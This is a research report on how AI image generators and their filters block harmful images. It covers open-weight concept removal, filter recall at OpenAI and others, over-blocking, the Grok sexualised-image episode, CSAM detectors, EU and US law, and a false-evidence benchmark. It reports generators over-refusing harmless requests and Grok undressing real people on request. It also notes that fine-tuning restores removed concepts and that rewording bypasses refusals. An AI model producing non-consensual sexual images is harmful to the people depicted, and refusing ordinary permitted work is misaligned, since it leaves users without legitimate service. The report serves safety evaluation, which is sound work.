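Nearly all of this evidence comes from old models. Even the software that Mansi and colleagues released in September 2026 runs its 12 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, though support for later versions is planned. Guidance-based safeguards, including Safe Latent Diffusion and Erased Stable Diffusion, don't transfer directly to generators such as FLUX Dev. None of these benchmarks includes preference training, so they can't show whether it works better than the alternatives.

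### Open weights and the cost of misuse

People can often recover removed concepts, and the developer of an open-weight model can't prevent this. Creţu and colleagues found that fine-tuning could reintroduce a concept even when every example of it had been removed from the original training data. They concluded that current methods of filtering children out of training data give limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight models.

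Against this, defenders of such safeguards can argue that they are worth having if they make misuse slower or more expensive. Creţu and colleagues offer a way to measure this, by estimating how long someone needs to get the forbidden image:

time needed = time to alter the model + time per image × number of images

Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance that one attempt succeeds from 50% to 5%. Someone who wants a 95% chance of at least one success then needs 59 attempts instead of five. At ten seconds each, that takes about ten minutes instead of one, which will hardly stop a determined person running the model on their own computer. But on a hosted service, 59 attempts give the operator many more opportunities to notice a pattern and suspend the account. People who never wanted such an image also benefit, because they encounter one a tenth as often.

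A determined user of an open-weight model can avoid most of those attempts by altering the model first. Creţu and colleagues therefore argue that a safeguard for open weights should make altering the model about as much work as training one from scratch. Existing methods of alteration are far quicker and cheaper. Most of the work and expense also falls on the first person to alter the model, since anyone else can download the altered copy. Sites that host models can make such copies harder to find by removing them, as they can with models trained on abuse material.

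Filtering and concept removal are therefore still worthwhile before an open release, mostly for people who use the model unmodified. But when developers decide whether to release the weights, they should assume that some users will have a version without these safeguards.

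## How do online services block harmful requests and images?

A hosted service can use safety filters, which are separate classifiers or models, to check every prompt, uploaded photograph and finished picture and block some of them. In OpenAI's current service, the filters stop very roughly 95% of the forbidden images that the company's test prompts would otherwise produce. Companies publish much less about the harmless requests their filters block.

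### From a fixed list to a model that reasons

Early versions of Stable Diffusion came with a filter that examined only the finished picture. It used CLIP to convert the picture into a vector v, then compared v with a stored vector u for each concept on a fixed list:

similarity = (v · u) / (|v| × |u|)

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the similarity was too high for any concept on the list, the filter withheld the picture. This check takes little computing, but it only catches listed concepts, which were mostly sexual. When Cheng and colleagues ran such a checker with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, it blocked 16.5% of their harmful sexual prompts, 1.5% of the violent ones and none of those about illegal activities.

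ChatGPT Images 2.5 checks a request three times. A language model first screens the wording. OpenAI's safety reasoning model then examines the prompt with any uploaded photographs, and later examines the finished picture. OpenAI trained the reasoning model to consider what the user is trying to get as well as the policy, so it doesn't depend on a list of concepts. Its findings also inform later reviews of accounts for biological misuse.

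Blocking a request at the early check saves the computation needed to generate an image, but this check has to predict what the generator will produce. The last check examines the finished image, so it can let through a suspicious request that produced something harmless.

OpenAI measured these contributions separately for the previous model, ChatGPT Images 2.0. Its *System Card* (2026) describes a test with 3,112 images from prompts designed to break the rules. An automated grader, which judged each image ten times, found 685 violations. The prompt check alone would have stopped 77.2% of them, the image check alone 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%.

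The prompt check and the image check tend to miss the same cases. The image check missed 87 violations, and the prompt check caught 60 of those (69%), compared with 77.2% on the full set. If the misses were independent, 2.9% of violations would have passed both checks, but 3.9% did.

Recall can also be a poor guide to what users see. In a mode where Images 2.0 reasons before it draws, the filters caught only 87.5% of violations, but just 0.8% of images were both forbidden and undetected, about the same as the 0.9% in the ordinary mode. This is because the reasoning model turned more of the harmful requests into harmless pictures, so only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22% in the ordinary mode.

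### How many forbidden images get through?

The table shows OpenAI's September 2026 results for the larger Images 2.5 model. The fifth column is a rough estimate of recall.

| Test prompts | Safe image | Blocked | Forbidden image shown | Blocked / (blocked + shown) | Shown by Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99.4% | 2.07% |
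| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 100% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 94% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% | 2.45% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 94% | 2.08% |

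The ratio counts every block as correct, but a prompt blocked before generation leaves no image to judge. If half of the blocked prompts would have produced a safe image, recall would be 91% overall and 64% for wrongdoing. Errors by the automated judge would also change the results. If 1% of the images it labeled safe were forbidden, the unsafe rate would be 1.86% instead of 1.09%, and recall would be about 92%.

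Some of the categories are also small. The wrongdoing percentages are consistent with a set of 245 prompts, with 25 blocked and seven forbidden images shown, which gives the 78% figure a 95% confidence interval of about 61% to 89%. The extremism figures are consistent with 39 prompts, in which case a perfect result would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 7%. The gap between sexual content and wrongdoing is still too large to be due to chance. A likely reason is that nudity is visible in an image, while an image that helps someone commit a crime can look ordinary.

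The unsafe rate fell from 1.64% to 1.09% between the two models, but neither this change nor any change within a category was statistically significant. OpenAI ran both models on the same prompts and used a test that counts only prompts where their outcomes differed. The sexual category appears to have gone from four forbidden images to one. Even if the remaining failure was one of the original four, only three outcomes changed, all for the better, and three changes in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). The share of safe images rose significantly, from 75.2% to 77.0%, while the share of blocked prompts fell.

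Converting these rates into a weekly number of harmful images requires knowing how many real requests resemble the test prompts. If one in 10,000 of the 4 billion weekly images came from such a request, about 4,400 forbidden images would reach users each week. If one in 100 did, the number would be about 436,000.

### Moderators for other developers

Developers without their own filter can download one, such as LlavaGuard, ShieldGemma 2 or Llama Guard 4. All three are multimodal models that take written rules as input along with the image, so in principle a service can change its rules without retraining the filter.

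*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) presents models that check images against a written policy. The default policy has nine categories, each listing what an image may and may not show. The model returns a rating, a category and a written reason. To teach it to follow the policy it was given, the researchers took some unsafe training images, changed the policy to permit the relevant category and relabelled the images as safe. A service in a country where cannabis is legal could likewise change the policy to allow pictures of it. On the researchers' own test set, the larger model had a recall of 91% and a precision of 88%. The smaller one takes about 0.075 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor, which is fast enough to check images as a service generates them.

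ShieldGemma 2, from Google, answers a yes-or-no question about whether the image breaks one stated policy. It has default policies for sexual, dangerous and violent content. Its score comes from the probabilities it gives to the two answers. Leaving out two adjustment constants, the formula is:

score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If "yes" has a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.6, the score is 0.33. A service that blocks at 0.5 would show this image, and one that blocks at 0.2 would withhold it.

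*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) reports that its model had 80% precision and 90% recall on violent images. LlavaGuard caught all the violent images under the same policy, but its precision was only 40%. Since 32% of the test images broke the policy, LlavaGuard must have flagged about 71% of the acceptable ones, compared with about 10% for ShieldGemma 2. But Google generated these test images with its own pipeline and judged them by its own policy. On outside images that Google relabelled, ShieldGemma 2's combined score for precision and recall on sexual content fell from 0.89 to 0.64, which was still higher than LlavaGuard's 0.42.

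Llama Guard 4 is a poor choice for checking a generator's output because Meta built it for chat models that discuss images. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* states that it is not designed to classify images alone and does not support AI-generated ones. It also misses many violations in its intended use, with a recall of 41% and a false positive rate of 9% for conversations with a single image, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering requests prevented more violations than filtering responses but led to more refusals.

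Outside tests suggest that these moderators follow new rules less well than they were designed to. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used an image editor to change only the offending part of unsafe images, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled the original and edited images under five policies, from one that allows everything to one that forbids a kiss. Averaged over the policies, LlavaGuard's larger model scored 44 out of 100, ShieldGemma 2 scored 28 and a version of Llama Guard scored 23. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model not specially trained for moderation, scored 49.

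The test has only 62 pairs of images, and some of the policies are deliberately odd. Piao and colleagues were also promoting their own moderator, which scored 49 at best. Still, the general model again beat all three moderators on the stricter of the two conventional policies. Developers should therefore test a moderator against their own rules before relying on it.

Even the old Stable Diffusion checker can do well on a narrow task. Piao and colleagues report that it scored 78.5 on sexual images from an outside benchmark, compared with 72.9 for ShieldGemma 2. This is hard to reconcile with the 16.5% that Cheng and colleagues found. The judges in Cheng's study saw the prompt as well as the picture, so they may have counted some fairly tame pictures as harmful.

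A filter's effect also depends on the generator it is used with. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested diffusion models and multimodal language models that generate images with the same image filter. The filter reduced unsafe output from both, but the multimodal models still produced more of it.

### Guardrails inside the generator

A filter outside the generator has to interpret the prompt with its own, often smaller, language model, and it sees the picture only after the service has paid to make it. InGuard, which Alibaba researchers presented in September 2026, uses the generator's own intermediate results instead. It has three parts:

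1. A small classifier reads the vectors that the text encoder has already produced and grades the prompt as benign, risky or unsafe. Unsafe prompts go no further.
2. For risky prompts, the system edits the vectors. It finds the words that contribute most to the risk and removes the part of their vectors that points towards unwanted concepts such as nudity, blood or a protected cartoon character.
3. Partway through denoising, a second classifier checks where the picture is heading and can stop the process.

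Half-finished pictures are too noisy for an ordinary image classifier, so InGuard estimates the finished latent instead. In a flow-matching model, the network already estimates the direction of travel v at each step between noise (t = 0) and image (t = 1), and the system can extend that path to its end:

estimated final latent = current latent + (1 − t) × v

If a number in the latent is 0.4 halfway through and v is 0.6, the estimate is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Computing this estimate takes no extra pass through the generator. The classifier, trained on latents, was almost as accurate on these estimates as an image classifier was on finished pictures. Stopping a request at this point saves 50% to 56% of the denoising steps.

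One test compared InGuard with a pair of outside filters on five open-weight models, using 10,000 prompts. Without filters, only 44% to 57% of requests ended safely. Both systems raised this to between 97% and 99%. They differed mainly on harmless requests. The outside filters blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of them, whereas InGuard blocked or noticeably altered only 2.6% to 4.5%.

*InGuard* does not establish which of the three parts produces the advantage, and some of it may come from tuning, since the two systems used different thresholds. Editing the vectors prevented unsafe images for 30% to 68% of the risky prompts that would otherwise have produced them, so the other parts still had to stop many requests. The training and test prompts came from the same pipeline and covered only pornography, gore and five cartoon characters. Hate and privacy, where the harm is harder to see, remain untested.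 Each generator also needs its own trained classifiers, and anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

Cheng and colleagues measured over-blocking with their harmless prompts that sound risky. They had chosen these prompts because Chameleon, an open chat model, often refused them. A language model then turned the prompts into harmful counterparts. The table gives average refusal rates for five set-ups from 2025 or earlier.

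| Set-up | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, with its tolerance for risky content at the lowest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with the similarity checker | 2.0% | 3.0% |

These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see because the researchers selected prompts that another model tended to refuse, so the comparison between set-ups is more useful. DALL·E 3's API refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 or FLUX1.1 Pro, so a better filter can improve both rates. Cheng and colleagues attribute this result to the API's use of a language model to check prompts.

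FLUX1.1 Pro, by contrast, relied on a filter that checked finished pictures. It refused 97% of harmful violent prompts but also 86.5% of harmless ones, and only 10% of harmful prompts about individuals' privacy. Such a filter can recognise blood but can't easily tell that an address in a picture belongs to a real person.

Some refusals seem to depend more on a prompt's wording than on whether it is harmful. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and FLUX1.1 Pro both refused more harmless prompts about illegal activities than harmful ones. In one pair, a request for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes failed, while a request for a realistic version in a warehouse succeeded. Rewording the harmless prompts cut ChatGPT's refusal rate in this category from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning.

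Over-blocking harms people whose ordinary work resembles forbidden content. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum about the image model of that name, a user complained that the filter was blocking entire categories of clothing and warned that small businesses and photographers would have to go back to slow, expensive photo shoots. *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, another post on the forum, reports that the filter blocked even sleepwear. Complaints like these can't show how common the problem is, but they identify harmless requests that a test should include.

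A stricter filter threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. At a loose setting with 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, the filter misses 200 harmful requests and blocks 4,995 harmless ones. At a strict setting with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, it misses 50 and blocks 49,950. The strict setting therefore blocks about 300 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it catches.

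Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm. If the filter's score is a reliable probability, a service that wants to minimise the total cost should block above this threshold:

threshold = cost of a needless refusal / (cost of a needless refusal + cost of a missed harm)

If missing a harmful image is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, the service should block anything with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. A service should therefore set a separate threshold for each category, with a much lower one for sexual images of children than for cartoon characters.

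### What companies disclose

OpenAI publishes more about its image filters than Google does. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), for the model known as Nano Banana Pro, lists prohibited content and reports that specialist teams tried to make the model break its rules. It mentions "safety filtering" as one of several safeguards but doesn't explain how the filters work. It gives scores for 16 kinds of image task, from rendering text to editing charts, but none for how often the model produces forbidden images or refuses harmless requests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card describes safety evaluations in similarly general terms.

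Google gives more detail for models that produce text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports how automated safety scores changed from the previous version, including a separate score for conversations about images. It also reports that unjustified refusals remained low. The score changes are fractions of a percentage point, and the card doesn't give the underlying rates, so a reader can't tell how often the model fails.

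xAI, Midjourney, Black Forest Labs (which makes FLUX) and ByteDance do not seem to have published a comparable breakdown of blocked and missed images. Outsiders can test the products, as Cheng and colleagues did with FLUX1.1 Pro, but they see only which requests fail.

OpenAI's disclosure has gaps too. In April 2026 it published separate recall figures for its prompt and image checks, but its September card gives only combined outcomes. Neither card gives a refusal rate for harmless requests, so the public can't tell how much of the filters' success comes from turning away legitimate users.

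## How well are sexual images of real people and of children prevented?

Prevention has been poor. Over 11 days in the winter of 2025–26, a mainstream chatbot produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images, and websites built to digitally undress people remain online despite a new European ban. Developers know least about how well they prevent sexual images of children, because testing a model by trying to generate them would be a crime.

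Non-consensual intimate imagery is sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without their consent. A filter can detect nudity in a picture, but not whether the person exists or consented. Some video services record people's consent to the use of their likeness, but an ordinary uploaded photograph has no such record. To be safe, a service has to refuse every sexual edit of a photograph that seems to show a real person, even if that person would have allowed it.

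### The Grok episode

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network X. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter photographs of real people, including by removing their clothes or putting them in sexual poses, according to The Independent. Users needed only a simple text request, as SpaceDaily reported, and Grok posted the results on X.

X first responded in early January by warning users that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). But a service can suspend an account only after the image has been made, when other people may already have seen it.

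The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, was one of two organisations that estimated how many images Grok made. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced over the 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH, with the help of AI, classed 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. It also reports that the sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

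With a random sample of this size, the sampling error in the 3 million estimate is only about 1%. The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Mistakes in judging the images could matter more than sampling error. Each sampled image represents about 230 others, so if 20 of the 101 showed young-looking adults, the estimate would fall by about 4,600.

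The New York Times made a separate count, which it described in an article included in a hearing record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). The newspaper used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 images that Grok posted from 1 to 7 January, and people then checked a selection of the results. Its conservative estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women, according to heise online's *Analyses*. This is compatible with the CCDH's figure, which also includes men and children and covers a slightly longer period.

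Neither count shows how many of the people were real and had not consented. "Sexualised" is also a broader term than those used in criminal law. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and some of these images may not meet the US legal definition, which requires sexually explicit conduct.

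On 9 January, X restricted the feature to paying users, for whom it worked as before. On 14 January, it added technical limits on undressing people. These limits applied to X, and Engadget reported about a week later that the separate Grok app was still undressing real people.

Reuters tested Grok after the January restrictions, using photographs of its own reporters and often telling Grok that the person shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests, so xAI could have prevented many of these images with safeguards that its competitors already had. Those safeguards also have limits, as researchers in 2026 still obtained prohibited images from leading services.

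Several countries blocked Grok. In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January, and X could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom (2026) published an update on the investigation and on X's handling of hate and terrorist content. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. Vergnolle argues that this law should already have helped prevent the episode, and asks whether Europe needs more rules or better enforcement of existing ones.

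### Websites and apps built to undress people

A nudification tool is a website or app that turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude. Its operator has no reason to install safeguards, since they would stop the product from working.

The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation checked the ten most popular nudification websites on 2 December 2026, the day the EU's ban took effect. Nine were still accessible in the EU, and the tenth, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be gone, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Visits are a poor measure of harm, because a visitor may make anywhere from no images to dozens. A check on the first day also can't show whether the ban will work, but it is a baseline for later checks.

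Better filters at OpenAI or Google won't affect these sites. Regulators can instead press the companies that help people find and install such tools, and the Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the tools from spreading. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues) calls the rapid identification of such models and services a critical gap. A site that hosts models can block exact copies of a known harmful model by comparing file fingerprints, but even a small modification to the model changes its fingerprint.

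### How much AI-made abuse material is there?

AI-made child sexual abuse material damages the reputation and mental health of children whose likeness it uses and re-victimises survivors of earlier abuse. Creţu and colleagues add that it may hinder investigations of real cases, because police have to work out which images show a child who needs help.

Counts of AI-made child sexual abuse material vary widely because they measure different things. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, confirmed 245 reports of such material in 2024. Those reports contained 7,644 images and a small number of videos, since one report can cover a web page with many images. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI releases a new safety blueprint* cites the IWF for a figure of more than 8,000 reports in the first half of 2025, up 14% from the year before. Given the 2024 figures, the 8,000 probably refers to images.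 The increase in video is much clearer, from 13 AI-made videos in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. These counts cover only what the IWF's analysts found or received, so they leave out images that people make and keep to themselves.

The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs a tipline that receives reports mostly from technology companies. It received about 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it had collected to train AI models, so most of the increase did not come from newly generated images. NCMEC's total therefore depends heavily on which companies search their data and how they report what they find.

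### Why developers can't run the obvious test

Testers have to generate images to measure how often a model produces unsafe ones, and Kale and colleagues point out that generating child abuse material is illegal. There is also no standard test set, because hardly anyone is allowed to possess the data. Developers can't use current extraction methods to check whether a model has memorised abuse images, such as those LAION-5B linked to, because those methods involve prompting the model for them.

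Companies rarely explain how they deal with sexual images of real people and of children. *Our Approach to Child Safety*, from the video-generator company Runway, says that the company tests its models for this risk "to the extent legally permissible". That phrase doesn't indicate how much testing takes place.

One lawful substitute is to test separately how often the system produces sexual images of adults and how well a detector recognises children in harmless pictures. These tests can't show how often a generator would produce sexual images of children, but they do show why a service's policy on adult content matters for child safety.

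Suppose one detector catches 98% of sexual images and another catches 94% of images showing children, the best result in the tests by Creţu and colleagues. A service that bans all sexual images can rely on the first detector alone, so it misses 2% of sexual images of children. A service that allows sexual images of adults has to block an image only when both detectors flag it. If their errors are independent, the share it catches is:

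0.98 × 0.94 = 0.92

This service misses about 8%, four times as many. The difference could be larger in practice, because the 94% figure covers children of all ages, and older teenagers are hard to tell from young adults.

Another substitute is a harmless concept, such as a child wearing glasses, which Creţu and colleagues used to test the filtering of training data. Their results show that a yes-or-no score can miss part of a safeguard's effect. Models trained on filtered data still drew children, but made them look at least six years older than unfiltered models did. Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary images of children removed most of this difference.

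### Detecting the material instead

Developers can also test the detectors that screen uploads and outputs. The oldest method is hash matching, which looks for copies of known abuse images. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* describes matching against a library from Thorn, a child protection non-profit, and against material OpenAI's staff have identified. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to an NCMEC list of known AI-made material. Hash matching stops known images from circulating, but it can't screen a generator's output because a newly generated image isn't on any list.

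A service needs a classifier to detect new abuse images. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. One combines a nudity detector with an age estimator, so it doesn't have to be trained on abuse images. The other is trained on confirmed abuse material held by an authorised body such as NCMEC, and can recognise a broader range of abuse. François and colleagues found fewer than five commercial classifiers for new material, and their makers had published almost nothing about how well they worked. Customers often couldn't tell which kind they were buying.

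OpenAI released a classifier of the second kind on 16 November 2026, free for approved organisations. NCMEC helped train and evaluate it. The classifier also indicates whether an image may be AI-generated, which could help investigators identify cases where a child may be in immediate danger. Applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a non-profit that offers free software for both tasks.

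OpenAI (2026) published a model card with the classifier, which other makers had avoided doing. The table combines the card's results, as cited by Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, with those in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

| Tester | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
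| OpenAI, on user uploads | 48% fewer flags than its existing tool, for about the same number of abusive images | Relative precision |
| fal, which hosts generative models | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | Precision at a strict setting |
| invideo AI, a video service | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Share of flags that led to action |
| SafetyKit, a moderation company | Detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animation | Recall on one kind of material |
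| OpenAI, on NCMEC data | Detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and 84.5% to 90.3% for other racial groups | Recall by group |

The first result helps the people who review flagged images. If the tool finds the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags, each flag is about 1.9 times (1 / 0.52) as likely to be correct. But the result doesn't measure how many abusive images both tools miss, which would require people to check a large sample of unflagged uploads.

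Most troubling, the classifier missed 38.7% of abuse images tagged as Black, 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that images of abused Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test data reflects real cases. They also note that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, because their makers don't publish such figures. Some companies fear that publishing weaknesses would help offenders, but François and colleagues reply that offenders find them anyway and that customers can't compensate for weaknesses they don't know about.

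OpenAI also added warnings to ChatGPT for users who try to find abuse material. The service deletes the conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and directs the user to specialist help. After repeated violations, OpenAI can close the account or report the user to the authorities.

A good classifier could screen a generator's output without a person looking at every image, but it doesn't make testing the generator legal, because the tester would still have to create the images. François and colleagues propose that bodies such as NCMEC run secure servers where developers could submit classifiers for testing on confirmed abuse material without seeing it. This would make classifiers easier to compare but leave the generators untested.

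In November 2025 the UK government tabled an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and organisations such as the IWF to test whether models can produce child abuse material. The proposal also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. Developers without authorisation would still face the same criminal law as before.

Authorised tests could provide the first direct unsafe rates for this category. But checking the images can traumatise reviewers, and a detailed public report might show offenders which models to use. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* recommends that US states both make sure their abuse laws cover AI and encourage providers' safety work.

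### What the law requires of safeguards

The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. It covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not given explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. According to the text quoted by Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a provider breaks the rule in either of two situations:

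1. The system is intended to produce such material.
2. The system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse.

An organisation that uses someone else's system breaks the rule only if its purpose is to make such material. Nudification sites fall under the first condition whatever filters they add. The second condition is aimed at general services like Grok. If the ban had applied in January 2026, xAI would have struggled to defend a feature that undressed people in images on request and had no effective technical limit for 16 days.

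Harder cases will depend on which safeguards count as adequate. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards, but the quoted provisions set no maximum failure rate. At the 0.52% unsafe rate for sexual prompts in OpenAI's September 2026 test, a service with 100,000 such requests a week would show about 520 forbidden images. A provider could call its safeguards reasonable because few competitors do better, but a regulator could answer that the law also requires safeguards to prevent the harm "reliably", and that 520 images a week is too many.

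Comparing a provider with its competitors is probably the most workable way to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. If three competitors refuse a request, as in the Reuters test, a provider that fulfils it can hardly claim that adequate measures were unavailable. This works less well for child sexual abuse material, because providers can't lawfully measure their own failure rates, which leaves a regulator with little to compare.

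The wording also leaves room for dispute about open-weight models. A developer could argue that any retraining is a "significant technical modification" that it isn't responsible for, while a regulator could argue that a quick and cheap change isn't significant.

The ban on images of adults might not cover some of the images from the Grok episode. It applies to "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini may be outside it, even if she finds it humiliating. The CCDH and the New York Times both counted sexualised images, so their totals don't show how many the ban would have covered.

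The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000. That may not deter a profitable operator, so blocking the site or removing it from app stores could matter more.

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

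The Act doesn't require a generator to have a prompt filter or an output check. It helps people whose images are already online, but only if they find out and file a request, and 48 hours is long enough for an image to spread through a school. Like the EU ban, it defines intimate images in a way that leaves out most pictures of people in swimwear. Britain also regulates the spread of such images, and in September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to put measures in place against illegal intimate images and deepfakes on their platforms.

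## How well are false evidence and election deception prevented?

Image generators almost never refuse to make false evidence. In an October 2026 test of 11 generators, they refused 2.45% of requests on average, and specialised safety filters missed more than half of the harmful images. It is much less clear whether such images have changed many votes.

### Harm without offensive content

A picture of a notice that a polling station has moved contains no nudity, blood or hateful symbols, so a filter that looks for those things will pass it. If the notice is false, it can still cost people their vote. *FVH-Bench*, the October test, uses the term functional visual harm for risks that come from what an image enables rather than what it depicts. It distinguishes five harmful functions:

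- **Action enablement:** a diagram makes a dangerous procedure easier to follow.
- **Evidence fabrication:** a forged bank statement supports a loan application.
- **Interface simulation:** a fake chat window shows a conversation that never took place.
- **Authority mimicry:** a false medical claim appears on what looks like a health agency's letterhead.
- **Persuasive packaging:** a cheerful cartoon poster promotes unsafe use of medicine.

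The prompts span ten risk domains, including chemical and biological risks, financial fraud, disinformation and sexual exploitation. GPT-5.4 agents planned the coverage, invented scenarios, wrote the requests and reviewed them. Five people then checked each request that passed the agents' review, and at least four had to agree that it had a clear harmful objective and the right labels. Of 750 candidates, 669 remained.

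Three multimodal models scored each image from 1 to 5 on how closely it followed the prompt, how fully it realised the harmful aim, and how usable it was for that aim.

| Generator | Refused | Followed the prompt | Realised the harmful aim | Usable for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 5.38% | 4.64 | 4.93 | 4.20 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 3.59% | 4.55 | 4.91 | 4.14 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 2.99% | 4.33 | 4.59 | 3.84 |
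| Nano Banana 2 Lite | 2.84% | 4.39 | 4.67 | 3.91 |
| Gemini Nano Banana | 2.69% | 4.01 | 3.93 | 3.67 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2.54% | 4.62 | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 2.54% | 4.09 | 4.37 | 3.73 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 1.94% | 4.06 | 4.56 | 3.87 |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1.05% | 4.57 | 4.76 | 4.18 |
| Wan 2.7 Image Pro | 0.90% | 3.79 | 3.83 | 3.53 |
| Wan 2.7 Image | 0.45% | 3.73 | 3.68 | 3.46 |

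GPT Image 2 refused most often (36 of 669 prompts), but the images it made were the most usable for harm. As in earlier benchmarks, more capable generators tended to score worse. Across the 11 models, how well a model followed the prompt correlated at 0.95 with how usable its images were for harm, so the two Wan models' low harm scores mainly reflect their weaker ability to generate images.

Forged records had the lowest average usability score of any kind of image, 3.57, compared with 4.09 for persuasive posters. That score may understate the danger, because the agent that wrote the prompts had instructions to use placeholders for sensitive details that a real forger would supply, such as a name and an account number, and the judges could lower the score for placeholders.

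The reliance on model judges is less of a concern because their scores on 300 images correlated at between 0.89 and 0.94 with the average scores of three human raters. But the raters used the same rubric and knew the intended harm, so their agreement with the judges doesn't show that an image would fool someone who came across it.

The prompts are a bigger concern. Models wrote them, and real forgers may ask for things differently. The reviewers who approved the requests also saw a description of the harmful scenario, while the generators received only the request. Some requests may therefore have looked less harmful on their own than they did to the reviewers, which would make fulfilling them more defensible than the refusal rate suggests.

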